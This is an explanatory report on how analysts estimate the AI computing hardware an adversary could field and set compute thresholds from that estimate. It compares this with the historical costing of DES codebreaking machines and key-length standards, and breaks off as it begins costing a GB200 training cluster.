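# Estimating how much AI computing hardware an adversary could field, and setting compute limits by it

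## What compute is, who the adversary is, and what a threshold limits

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word can mean a quantity of arithmetic or the hardware that performs it. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and governments have begun to regulate AI through compute. The United States restricts which chips its firms may sell to China, and the European Union places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of arithmetic. Some researchers want an international agreement that would stop the largest training runs.

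Each of these rules depends on an estimate of how much computing hardware an adversary could build, buy, rent or hide. A limit on AI training has no effect if it is far above what an adversary could run. If it is so low that a few hundred chips could break it, inspectors have to be able to find a few hundred chips. "Adversary" here means any party whose capacity the limit must allow for, including a treaty partner on good terms. Most published estimates are of China's capacity, from a US perspective, but the methods would work for any country.

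### Operations, speed and time

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP/s.

The usual reference chip is the H100, which the American firm Nvidia released in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on numbers 16 bits long and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. Both values follow from the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the American export-control measure of speed multiplied by bit length. No real training run sustains the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a run does achieve is its utilisation. That gives the relation on which nearly everything else depends:

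training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A cluster of 1,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, delivers 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 50% utilisation. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take it two million seconds, or about 23 days. A hundred chips would need about 231 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists a single data centre that had reached the computing power of 300,000 H100s by June 2025. At the same utilisation, that site would perform 10²⁴ operations in under two hours.

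The 50% is a reasonable planning figure for a competent developer. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which 370,000 H100-hours yield 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 49% of the 16-bit peak. This is only a regulator's worked example, and an evader with a slow network or inexperienced engineers should expect less.

The size of a run can also be estimated from the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes both the hardware-based method and one based on the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In another of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The stated total of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP comes to six operations per parameter per token. Developers in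 the EU may use either method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). An analyst studying an adversary usually has to start from the chips, because a secret project does not publish its parameter count and a project that has not begun has none.

### Where H100-equivalents mislead

Countries and companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts commonly count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

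Memory is the clearest problem. IFP's analysis of Nvidia's H100 and H200 notes that both contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, so they count as equal. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and moves 4.8 terabytes a second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes and moves 3.35 terabytes a second, according to the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. HBM sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Having more of it makes the H200 distinctly better at inference, which means running a finished model.

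A chip's rated speed can differ greatly from its useful capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, in a result from November 2026, that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The capacity figure comes from an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. H100e alone will therefore give a wrong estimate of how many agents a rival could run. It works better for estimating the size of a training run, because the analyst can account for some of the hardware's weaknesses in the utilisation figure.

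Networking also distorts the count. A thousand chips with fast links in one hall can train a large model together, but they would struggle to if spread over a hundred offices, even though their H100e total would be the same. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers that a chip with high advertised FLOP/s may lose much of it to memory bandwidth or other parts of the system. This matters when comparing countries. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put Nvidia's B200 at about three times Huawei's Ascend 910C on paper. Three of the Huawei chips then count as one B200, whether or not Huawei's links and software let them do the same work.

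A chip's H100e figure also depends on numerical precision. A chip that matches the H100 on 16-bit numbers but has no 8-bit mode counts as one H100 for a developer who trains in 16 bits, but only half of one for a developer who trains in 8 bits. Most chips double their speed when the numbers halve in length, so the choice of precision rarely changes a ranking, but an H100e figure without a stated precision can be off by a factor of two.

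### Stock, flow and rented chips

The stock of compute is all the hardware that exists on a given date, and the flow is the hardware added over a quarter or a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. That total includes chips that have worn out and chips not yet installed in a data centre. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

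If growth of 2.5 times a year continues for several years, about 60% of all the capacity ever sold will have shipped in the latest twelve months, and 84% in the latest twenty-four. An inventory one year out of date would therefore miss more than half of the hardware. Supply restrictions would take effect quickly for the same reason. If a country's purchases had kept pace with the world's and it then lost a full year of deliveries, it would have 40% of the compute it expected.

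Where compute is located is a separate question from who controls it. Epoch AI estimates on its hardware page that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Chinese developers use more than that. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in South-East Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese owners, as American export rules permit. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, having built up a cluster of Nvidia chips before the bans.

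Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes one such project. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. If each server held eight H100s, a common configuration, the servers had about 2,400 chips in total, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days at 50% utilisation. Larger deals have followed, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports talks over clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference.

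Rented chips belong in an estimate of what a rival can train this year, but they count for much less in an estimate of what it could use in a crisis or after a treaty begins, because the owner can cut off access. Congress may also block such rentals. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* describes the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the US Commerce Department regulate remote use of restricted chips. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate had yet to act.

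AI companies outside China rent too. OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on rented hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), while Google DeepMind cannot use much of the hardware its parent company owns.

### Who the adversary is

A rival state has accepted no limit on its compute, so it will field as much as its money, factories and foreign suppliers allow. The estimate therefore has to cover the state's whole capacity and how fast that could grow.

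A cheating treaty partner accepts a limit and breaks it in secret. The hardware that matters is what inspectors do not know about, plus what the partner could make before anyone noticed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "breakout time" for how long a given prohibited activity would take. One of its open questions is how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip.

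A private evader is a company or criminal group inside a country that enforces the rules. It cannot build a chip factory, so it has to buy, rent or collect hardware, perhaps gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in compliance checks, expect such actors to obtain only small amounts of hardware, because buying a large fraction of all gaming cards would be conspicuous.

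The same rule can work against one of these parties and fail against another. Aarne and Petrie think a census of data-centre chips would achieve high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips. But they concede that it could hardly rule out a secret government site, because a state can pressure its own companies to falsify their records.

### What a threshold limits

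A limit on training runs, or training-compute threshold, is a number of FLOP above which a government bans a run, requires a report of it, or regulates the resulting model. It is closely related to what regulators worry about, but an inspector can't check compliance by counting chips alone. The count shows what could run in a building, but calculating the FLOP a run used also requires knowing how many hours the chips ran and at what utilisation.

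A cluster threshold is an amount of connected hardware above which the owner must register it or accept monitoring. Inspectors can check it by counting the hardware, but it doesn't limit how long the hardware runs. The hundred H100s that needed 231 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP might stay below such a threshold, so whoever sets it has to decide how long an evader would be willing to wait.

A limit on exported chips sets a level of performance above which a seller needs a licence or may not sell at all. It restricts chips entering a country but does not affect those already there. Aarne and Petrie credit the American definition, as revised in October 2023, with covering the right chips, citing the shift from legal workarounds to widespread smuggling. The smuggling leaves it unclear whether the policy itself has succeeded.

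### Why governments chose compute

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the standard case for starting with compute. They argue that large clusters are easy to detect, and calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Chips are physical, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them, whereas a published algorithm is easy to copy. Inspectors can count chips and check their specifications, and few firms make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

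Sastry and colleagues themselves qualify the first of these points. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing. Barnett and Scher want to halt frontier development and would rely on compute to enforce the halt, but they doubt that the advantage will last. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, developers may learn to spread training over many sites, and more countries may start making their own chips.

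Aarne and Petrie reply that algorithmic improvements usually help those with the most compute as well. The largest developers therefore stay ahead and can use their models for defence, and regulators need only govern a moving frontier. This argument is persuasive for a regime that lets the frontier move, but it has little force under a halt, because no permitted developer is pulling ahead and inspectors must account for smaller amounts of hardware each year.

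### From a machine on paper to a number in a rule

Analysts reach a defensible limit through a chain of estimates. They design a machine on paper that could do the forbidden job and work out what it would cost. Then they estimate how much of that hardware the adversary could get at any price, given its factories, memory supply and imports, and add up these sources to get a national total. Some of that total may stay hidden from inspectors. Applying the training-compute relation to the hidden share, for as long as the adversary can wait, gives the size of the training run that the limit must allow for. Errors accumulate from one estimate to the next. Even for chip sales, where company accounts exist, most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals (ranges the estimator thinks are 90% likely to contain the true value) span about a factor of two.

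## How codebreaking machines were costed and key lengths set

Cryptographers made a similar chain of estimates long before anyone proposed a limit on AI training. A cipher's key length is a public safety limit, because the key must be long enough that no likely adversary can try every possible key. Choosing the length therefore requires estimating what hardware that adversary could afford. A civil-liberties group eventually built the hardware to break one cipher, which tested the estimates made on paper.

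The cipher is the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM developed it, and the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the American agency now called NIST, published it for comment in March 1975 and made it a federal standard in 1977, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. DES scrambles text in blocks of 64 bits under a secret key of 56 bits. An adversary who has a scrambled block and knows the original text can try one key after another until the two match. This is exhaustive key search. There are 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, and on average the right one turns up halfway through, after 2⁵⁵ trials:

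average search time = 2⁵⁵ ÷ (number of chips × keys per second per chip)

The relation resembles the one for training compute, but it needs no utilisation term because each chip searches its own range of keys and rarely needs to communicate.

### Machines on paper

When the government proposed DES in 1975, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie guessed that a machine to break it in a week would cost $650 million. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls that he and Martin Hellman then lowered the estimate to $20 million and one day. They published the new estimate in 1977. Zodpe, Wani and Mehta (2013), in *Hardware Implementation of Algorithm for Cryptanalysis*, describe the design as a million chips with an expected search time of 12 hours. That is half of Diffie's day because an average search covers half the keys. Each chip would have to test about 830,000 keys a second, and to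 stay within $20 million, the whole machine could cost only $20 per chip.

NBS set a workshop the problem of designing such a machine. Speakers there expected logic chips to grow from about 3,000 gates in 1975 to about 250,000 in 1981, doubling every eleven months. Forecasts that relied on future technology varied widely. In 1981 Robert Jueneman predicted that by 1995 a $10 million machine would find a key in two seconds. Garon and Outerbridge later predicted that a $1 million machine in 1995 would need nine days. Scaled to the same budget, the two forecasts differ by a factor of almost 40,000.

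### Wiener's parts list

Wiener avoided forecasts in *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993) by designing a machine down to the individual logic gates, for a chip process that was already mature. He worked at Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telephone-equipment laboratory, and Diffie compares his machine to a telephone switch specialised for attacking DES.

Wiener's chip has separate circuitry for each of the 16 rounds of DES encryption, so it can work on 16 keys at once. It finishes testing one key on every tick of its 50 MHz clock, or 50 million keys a second. Each chip would cost $10.50 in batches of at least 10,000.

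Chips make up only 61% of the price of Wiener's machine. It also needs small controllers to distribute ranges of keys and collect the results. A finished board with 120 chips costs $1,725, of which the chips are $1,260. Shelves, power supplies, fans and a PC bring the price of a frame of 5,760 chips to about $100,000. Electrical power limited how tightly the boards could be packed. A shelf had room for 25, but its power supplies could comfortably run only 12, so an estimate based on space alone would have given about twice the achievable density.

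Ten frames cost $1 million and hold 57,600 chips, which is enough to check his headline figure:

57,600 × 50,000,000 = 2.88 × 10¹² keys per second

2⁵⁵ ÷ (2.88 × 10¹²) ≈ 12,500 seconds ≈ 3.5 hours

Wiener also answered a common objection to earlier designs, that such a large machine would break down before it finished a search. Using his employer's test data on component failures, he calculated that the $1 million machine would fail about once every 40 days, or once for every 270 keys it found. He estimated that development would add about $500,000 to the hardware price, covering ten months' work by three people at $100,000 each and $200,000 for help with chip and board layout.

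A costed design thus needs a stated workload, the speed of a specified component, and its price at a stated volume. It also has to cover the surrounding equipment, the power supply, the failure rate, and the staff and months needed for development. This detail lets a sceptic dispute one entry at a time. Anyone who thinks $10.50 is too low for the chip can double it, which raises the cost of the machine from $1 million to $1.6 million.

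Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search An Update* (1997) was less thorough. It assumed that four copies of the old circuit would now fit in the same area of silicon and that the clock would rise to 75 MHz. Each chip would then be six times as fast for the same money, and the $1 million machine would find a key in 35 minutes. Wiener called such scaling a poor substitute for a careful design. He also warned that his prices left out one-time design costs of up to half a million dollars, so the first copy of his $10,000 machine, which takes 2.5 days to find a key, could cost $510,000.

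### Why ordinary computers gave the wrong answer

American officials were meanwhile telling Congress that DES was very hard to break. In June 1997, William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), testified about a contest in which volunteers on the internet had just found a DES key. He said the search had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and that the same effort would have taken 7,000 years with a 64-bit key. *Cracking DES*, a book by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, reprints his testimony.

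The arithmetic is wrong even for ordinary computers. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 56-bit one, and 256 times 96 days is 67 years. But the larger error was assuming the search would run on ordinary computers. Wiener had calculated four years earlier that a $10 million machine of his design would find a 64-bit key in 3.7 days.

General-purpose computers are slow at DES because much of the cipher is moving single bits around, which takes instructions on a processor but only wires on a custom chip. Several of these steps in Wiener's design contain no gates. A Sun workstation of the time tested 20,000 keys a second, so one $10.50 chip was as fast as 2,500 workstations. By 1997, Wiener estimated, 21 of the updated chips would have matched all the computers in the volunteers' effort.

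The cost advantage of codebreaking chips is a separate question, because workstations are more useful and people can rent them. Smith (1998), in a post to a cryptography mailing list, estimated that leasing 68,859 Macintosh computers for a month to find one key would cost $3.6 million. The leased machines would take about 20 times as long as Wiener's $100,000 frame and cost about 35 times as much, so the frame was about 700 times as efficient. This understates the frame's advantage, because its owner can reuse it to find more keys, while the lease covers only one.

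The mistake persisted after DES. In *Quantifying Shannon's Work Function for Cryptanalytic Attacks*, van Son (2018) calls it a common error to treat an office computer as an efficient codebreaking device, and notes that people are surprised each time cheap specialised processors beat one. EFF speculated that the officials who gave the DES figures were instead misleading the public on purpose, so that people would keep using a cipher the agencies could read. Whether or not that was true, an agency that estimates an adversary's hardware may also have an interest in what the estimate turns out to be.

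Secrecy is another reason to assume custom hardware. Diffie thought a network of borrowed computers was good for winning contests but useless to an adversary who must keep the work secret. A purpose-built machine is easier to hide, and so is its cost. Diffie recalled Wiener's remark that a director at Bell-Northern could have concealed the cost in a departmental budget.

### The machine that EFF built

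EFF set out in 1997 to show that the officials were wrong. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget of about $210,000, with $80,000 for designing, integrating and testing the machine and $130,000 for materials. The final cost was "well under" $250,000. Fewer than ten people worked on the machine, none full-time, and volunteers wrote the software. In July 1998 the machine won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours.

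Sources disagree on the machine's size. The book gives 1,536 chips, on 24 boards of 64, but it went to press before the full machine existed, so that was the plan. *DES Key Search Machine Design Information*, from Cryptography Research, the firm that led the design, gives 27 boards and over 1,800 chips. EFF's log of the contest confirms the 27 boards, which would hold 1,728 chips at 64 each; the firm's higher number may include spares. Each chip has 24 search units, so full boards would have had 41,472 units, but the log records only 37,050 at work, equivalent to about 1,544 perfect chips. EFF mentions fabrication defects in the first batch, which would explain why about a tenth of the units were missing.

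Each unit tested 2.5 million keys a second, so 37,050 units together tested 92.6 billion a second. The average over the whole run was lower, at 88.8 billion, partly because the team began with 26 boards and stopped twice for a few minutes.

The 56-hour search was partly lucky, because the machine found the key after trying 24.8% of the possibilities. An average search would take about 4.5 days and a complete one nine days. Zodpe and colleagues write that the machine could search exhaustively in 56 hours, which is four times its actual speed. A defender who relies on the average search time can also underestimate the risk. Wiener considered someone who changes keys every five minutes because a search takes 35 minutes on average. The search time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 70 minutes, so the attacker still has a 1 in 14 chance of finding each key before it changes.

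Cost predictions from the two decades before 1998 were less accurate than Dr. Dobb's' *The Current State of DES* (1998) judged when it called them "dead-on". The table compares the designs by multiplying the price of the hardware by the average search time, since twice the money buys roughly half the time. It also includes COPACOBANA, a machine from 2006 that Zodpe and colleagues describe. COPACOBANA used 120 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips that the buyer can reconfigure after purchase.

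| Machine | Hardware price | Keys per second | Average search | Million dollar-hours per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977, on paper | $20 million | 830 billion | 12 hours | 240 |
| Wiener, 1993, on paper | $1 million | 2,900 billion | 3.5 hours | 3.5 |
| Wiener, 1997, on paper | $1 million | 17,000 billion | 35 minutes | 0.6 |
| EFF, 1998, built | $130,000 | 93 billion | 4.5 days | 14 |
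| COPACOBANA, 2006, built | under $10,000 | about 50 billion | about a week | about 2 |

EFF's machine was four times as expensive per key as Wiener's design of five years earlier, and about 24 times as expensive as his update. Each of its chips tested 60 million keys a second, compared with 50 million for Wiener's, but cost about $80 including its share of the boards and cabinets, compared with $17 for his. EFF bought thousands of chips rather than tens of thousands, and says that spending more on design would have made each chip cheaper or faster. But Wiener overestimated the cost of development, which EFF managed for $80,000 plus free labour.

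The paper designs were right that a small organisation could break DES, but their estimates of its hardware cost per key were off by a factor of 4 to 24. That is a good result for this kind of estimate, though a machine made of identical parts that barely interact is about the easiest case.

Worse errors than these can be found with simple arithmetic. Zodpe and colleagues say their proposed search machine, built on a single FPGA, could cover all DES keys in about five days. It has 256 search circuits running at 323.5 MHz, and each circuit needs 16 clock cycles per key. The machine would therefore test 5.2 billion keys a second and take about 160 days to cover them all.

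### From budgets to key lengths

To get from a price per broken key to a key length, somebody has to decide which adversary to defend against and for how long. The Business Software Alliance, an industry body, hired seven cryptographers, including Diffie and Wiener, to do this. Their report seems to have come out of a one-day meeting in Chicago, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996).

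In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) ranked attackers by budget and assumed each would use the best tool it could afford. The poorest was a hacker with scavenged computer time. Richer attackers could buy FPGAs, and those with $300,000 or more could order custom chips.

| Attacker | Budget | Best tool | Average time for a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
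|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | almost nothing | scavenged computers | infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker | $400 | FPGA | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGAs | 18 months | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | custom chips | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Large company | $10 million | custom chips | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | custom chips | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

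The group's main advice was to use keys of at least 75 bits for data in use at the time and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so a 75-bit key, which is 19 bits longer than a DES key, would take the agency 73 days to break instead of 12 seconds. The agency could still break such keys, but if it wrote off its $300 million machine over three years, each one would cost about $20 million, which is more than most commercial secrets are worth. The 15 additional bits in a 90-bit key allow for an adversary about 33,000 times as capable.

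An attacker's budget class depends on what it could gain as well as what it owns. Banks used DES to protect transfers of several billion dollars a day. Gilmore (1993), in *Crack DES in 3.5 hours for only $1,500,000!*, argued that a criminal could recover the full cost of Wiener's machine, including development, within a day of finishing it. If so, a gang that could borrow the money would belong in a higher class than one judged by its savings alone.

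The $300,000 row looks optimistic in hindsight. EFF spent $210,000 on a machine that took 4.5 days, not the estimated three hours, and Wiener's allowance for development alone would have used up the department's budget. The error did no harm because the advice rested on the top row, but a similar error would matter a good deal in a rule aimed at a small evader.

Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul turned this kind of judgement into a formula in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They start from a year in which the user believes that DES was still safe enough, and let the adversary grow from there:

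key length in year y = 56 + 12(y − s)/m + (y − s)/b, rounded up

Here s is the base year (1982 by default), m is the number of months in which the hardware a dollar buys doubles (18 by default), and b is the number of years in which the adversary's budget doubles (10 by default). Each doubling adds one bit to the required key length. For 2026, 44 years after the base year, the hardware term is 12 × 44 ÷ 18 = 29.3 bits and the budget term is 44 ÷ 10 = 4.4 bits. Adding these to the starting value of 56 bits gives 89.7, which rounds up to a 90-bit key.

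Changing the formula's inputs shows how much each assumption matters. If hardware per dollar doubles every 24 months instead of 18, the key length for 2026 drops to 83 bits, and the assumed adversary is about 160 times weaker. Moving the base year back to 1977, for a user who believed Diffie and Hellman at the time, adds almost four bits. Doubling the budget every five years instead of ten adds 4.4 bits.

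Lenstra and Verheul's method gives 67 bits for 1996, eight fewer than Blaze and colleagues recommended that year. The two methods add almost the same number of bits over time, about 15 in 20 years, but they have different starting points. Lenstra and Verheul start from what gave adequate commercial protection in 1982, while Blaze and colleagues wanted to keep out an intelligence agency with $300 million. The choice of adversary changed the assumed hardware by a factor of about 250, a gap that better estimates of chip prices would not have closed.

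### When nobody has built the machine

DES is unusual because the debate over its key length ended with a publicly built machine that could break it. Other limits rest on estimates that nobody has publicly tested.

RSA, a widely used system for exchanging keys and signing messages, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into its two primes. In *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWIRL Device* (2003), Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer designed a machine for sieving, the most laborious step of factoring. They estimated that a $10 million device could finish the sieving for a 1024-bit RSA key in under a year. They analysed its critical components in detail but built nothing, and no one else has announced a full-size version. In 2020, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues set a public factoring record by factoring an 829-bit number on ordinary processors.

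The estimate for TWIRL also needed more assumptions than Wiener's did. Wiener knew that his machine would have to search 2⁵⁵ keys on average, while Shamir and Tromer had to estimate the amount of sieving for a number much larger than any yet factored. Their device also has to move large amounts of data between its parts. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* shows that counting only processor steps can greatly understate the cost of an attack. One standard attack on a system with n possible values takes roughly n^(1/2) steps, but its full cost grows as n^(2/3). For n = 2¹⁶⁰, the two differ by a factor of about 100 million.

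*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the Logjam attack, examined what codebreaking a state could afford. Many websites and private networks used the same few 1024-bit prime numbers to agree on their keys. An attacker could do one enormous calculation for a prime and then break individual connections with little further computation. The team carried out the attack on 512-bit primes and extrapolated that the calculation for a 1024-bit prime would take one processor core about 45 million years. They thought a custom machine that could handle one such prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars, at a time when the NSA was spending about $10 billion a year.

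Estimating a rival's AI hardware requires similar reasoning about a large workload, an assumed gain from special chips, and a state budget to compare with the price. The team added that leaked NSA documents were consistent with such a break. The documents are weak evidence because they could also fit other methods of getting the keys. But defenders could switch to longer primes without settling the question, and switching was a small burden compared with what a state might read.

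### What does not carry over to AI

A cipher designer can safely overestimate the adversary, because adding ten bits to a key multiplies the attacker's work by about a thousand and slows the legitimate user only slightly. Van Son notes that many applications aim for 128 bits or more for this reason, which is 38 bits more than the Lenstra-Verheul figure for 2026. A similar margin in a limit on AI compute would be more burdensome. Lowering the limit by a factor of a thousand would catch a great many harmless projects, and inspectors would have to look for clusters a thousandth of the size.

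A DES chip could work alone for half an hour before it needed new instructions, but chips that train a large model together depend on fast links, so adding up chip speeds gives a less accurate estimate of an AI cluster's performance. However, the AI analyst is less likely to repeat Crowell's mistake, because the reference machine for AI is already a specialised chip and a secret design could not easily be thousands of times better.

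The most serious difference from AI is that the workload for breaking DES was known and stayed the same. Trying keys took 2⁵⁵ trials on average in 1975, and it still did in 1998. Mathematicians had found cleverer attacks by then, but these needed 2⁴⁷ known or chosen blocks of text, and Wiener dismissed them as only of theoretical interest. Everyone who costed a DES machine could therefore argue about chips and prices alone. For AI, nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a model with a given dangerous capability, and the number falls as developers find better methods.

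Lenstra and Verheul did face a falling workload with RSA, because factoring methods keep improving. They added a third growth term, which by default halves the attacker's work every 18 months. But they could measure the starting point from numbers already factored. An AI regulator who borrowed the formula could estimate the growth terms from data on chips, budgets and algorithms, but would have no agreed figure to replace the 56.

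## What an AI training machine costs, and how the cost changes over time

Wiener's method of costing a DES machine part by part also works for AI. The parts are easier to specify than his were, because the machines that train leading models are on sale. Their prices are harder to find because large buyers negotiate in private, so the cost breakdown below relies on analysts' estimates from 2025.

### A bill for a hundred racks

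The example is a cluster of 100 GB200 NVL72 racks. Each rack links 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, so closely that software can use them almost as one large processor. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* says a rack has a peak speed of 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and draws 145 kilowatts. The cluster therefore has 7,200 chips, matches the peak speed of about 18,000 H100s, and draws 14.5 megawatts.

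Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimate that a very large cloud company pays $3.1 million for a rack, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. Both prices include the high-bandwidth memory, which comes in the same package as the chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a cost of $14 billion per gigawatt of server power for the building, cooling, electrical equipment and land.

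Buildings last longer than chips, so their annual costs should be calculated at different rates. Epoch AI's cost model of a large data centre uses an annual charge of 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks and 13% for the building. Both rates cover wear and the cost of capital. The model prices electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and adds 14% for cooling and other overheads.

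| Item | Purchase price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, with chips and memory | $310 million | $74.4 million |
| Networking, storage and other equipment | $80 million | $19.2 million |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | $203 million | $26.4 million |
| Electricity | | $8.6 million |
| Total | $593 million | $128.6 million |

Epoch AI's full model, which also includes staff, maintenance and tax, gives a total of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $123 million a year for a cluster this size. Leaving out those three items therefore matters less than the uncertainty about the building.

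The cost of one operation is the total cost divided by the useful work:

cost per FLOP = total cost ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × share of time in use × life)

Suppose the cluster achieves 40% utilisation and is in use 80% of the time. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives:

1.8 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 0.8 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year

$128.6 million ÷ (1.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ $7 × 10⁻¹⁹ per FLOP

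A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP then costs about $700,000 and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million, or about $7 × 10⁻¹⁹ per FLOP. Patel and Nishball's estimate for Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, is similar. They price its main training run at $29.1 million on H100s. That run took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (six operations per parameter per token, for 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens), so it cost about $8 × 10⁻¹⁹ per FLOP.

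Both figures cover only the final, successful run. Patel and Nishball stress that researchers' pay, earlier experiments and failed runs are additional costs.

The result also depends on the owner keeping the machine busy for years. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, rising to $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. An adversary who wanted one model and abandoned the 100-rack cluster after a year would have to spread the whole purchase price over that year's work, so each operation would cost nearly five times as much.

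A small evader faces a similar problem. Two racks would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 80 days at 40% utilisation. With networking, they cost $7.8 million. That is 11 times the $700,000 above, because the run uses only a small part of the racks' life. A medium-sized company could still afford them.

Electricity makes up only about 7% of the annual cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a report on an analyst's estimates, assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the annual cost here by about 5%. Cheap power is therefore a weak reason to expect cheap training, though a power shortage can stop a well-funded project.

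### How much of the peak speed a developer gets

The 40% utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Patel and Nishball benchmarked the training of a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Utilisation with 16-bit numbers rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 on the same hardware. They also measured 54% for Llama 3 405B on about 2,300 H100s, but Meta had achieved only 41% when it trained the model on 16,000.

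Many newer models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. This saves arithmetic but requires more communication between chips, which usually lowers utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for one recent model in steady running on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% counting the slow periods after restarts. At 21%, each operation costs nearly twice as much as in the worked example. The model may still be good value, because a mixture of experts may need far fewer operations.

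Using shorter numbers increases computing speed by less than the hardware specifications suggest. In the Llama 3 405B benchmark, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubled the theoretical peak speed but cut utilisation from 54% to 43%, so actual speed rose by a factor of about 1.6.

New hardware can also be unreliable. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, largely because the copper connections between the chips kept failing and the tools for diagnosing the faults were poor. An adversary with stolen or smuggled racks and no help from Nvidia's engineers would probably have had more trouble than the American cloud companies did.

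### Why custom chips gain so little

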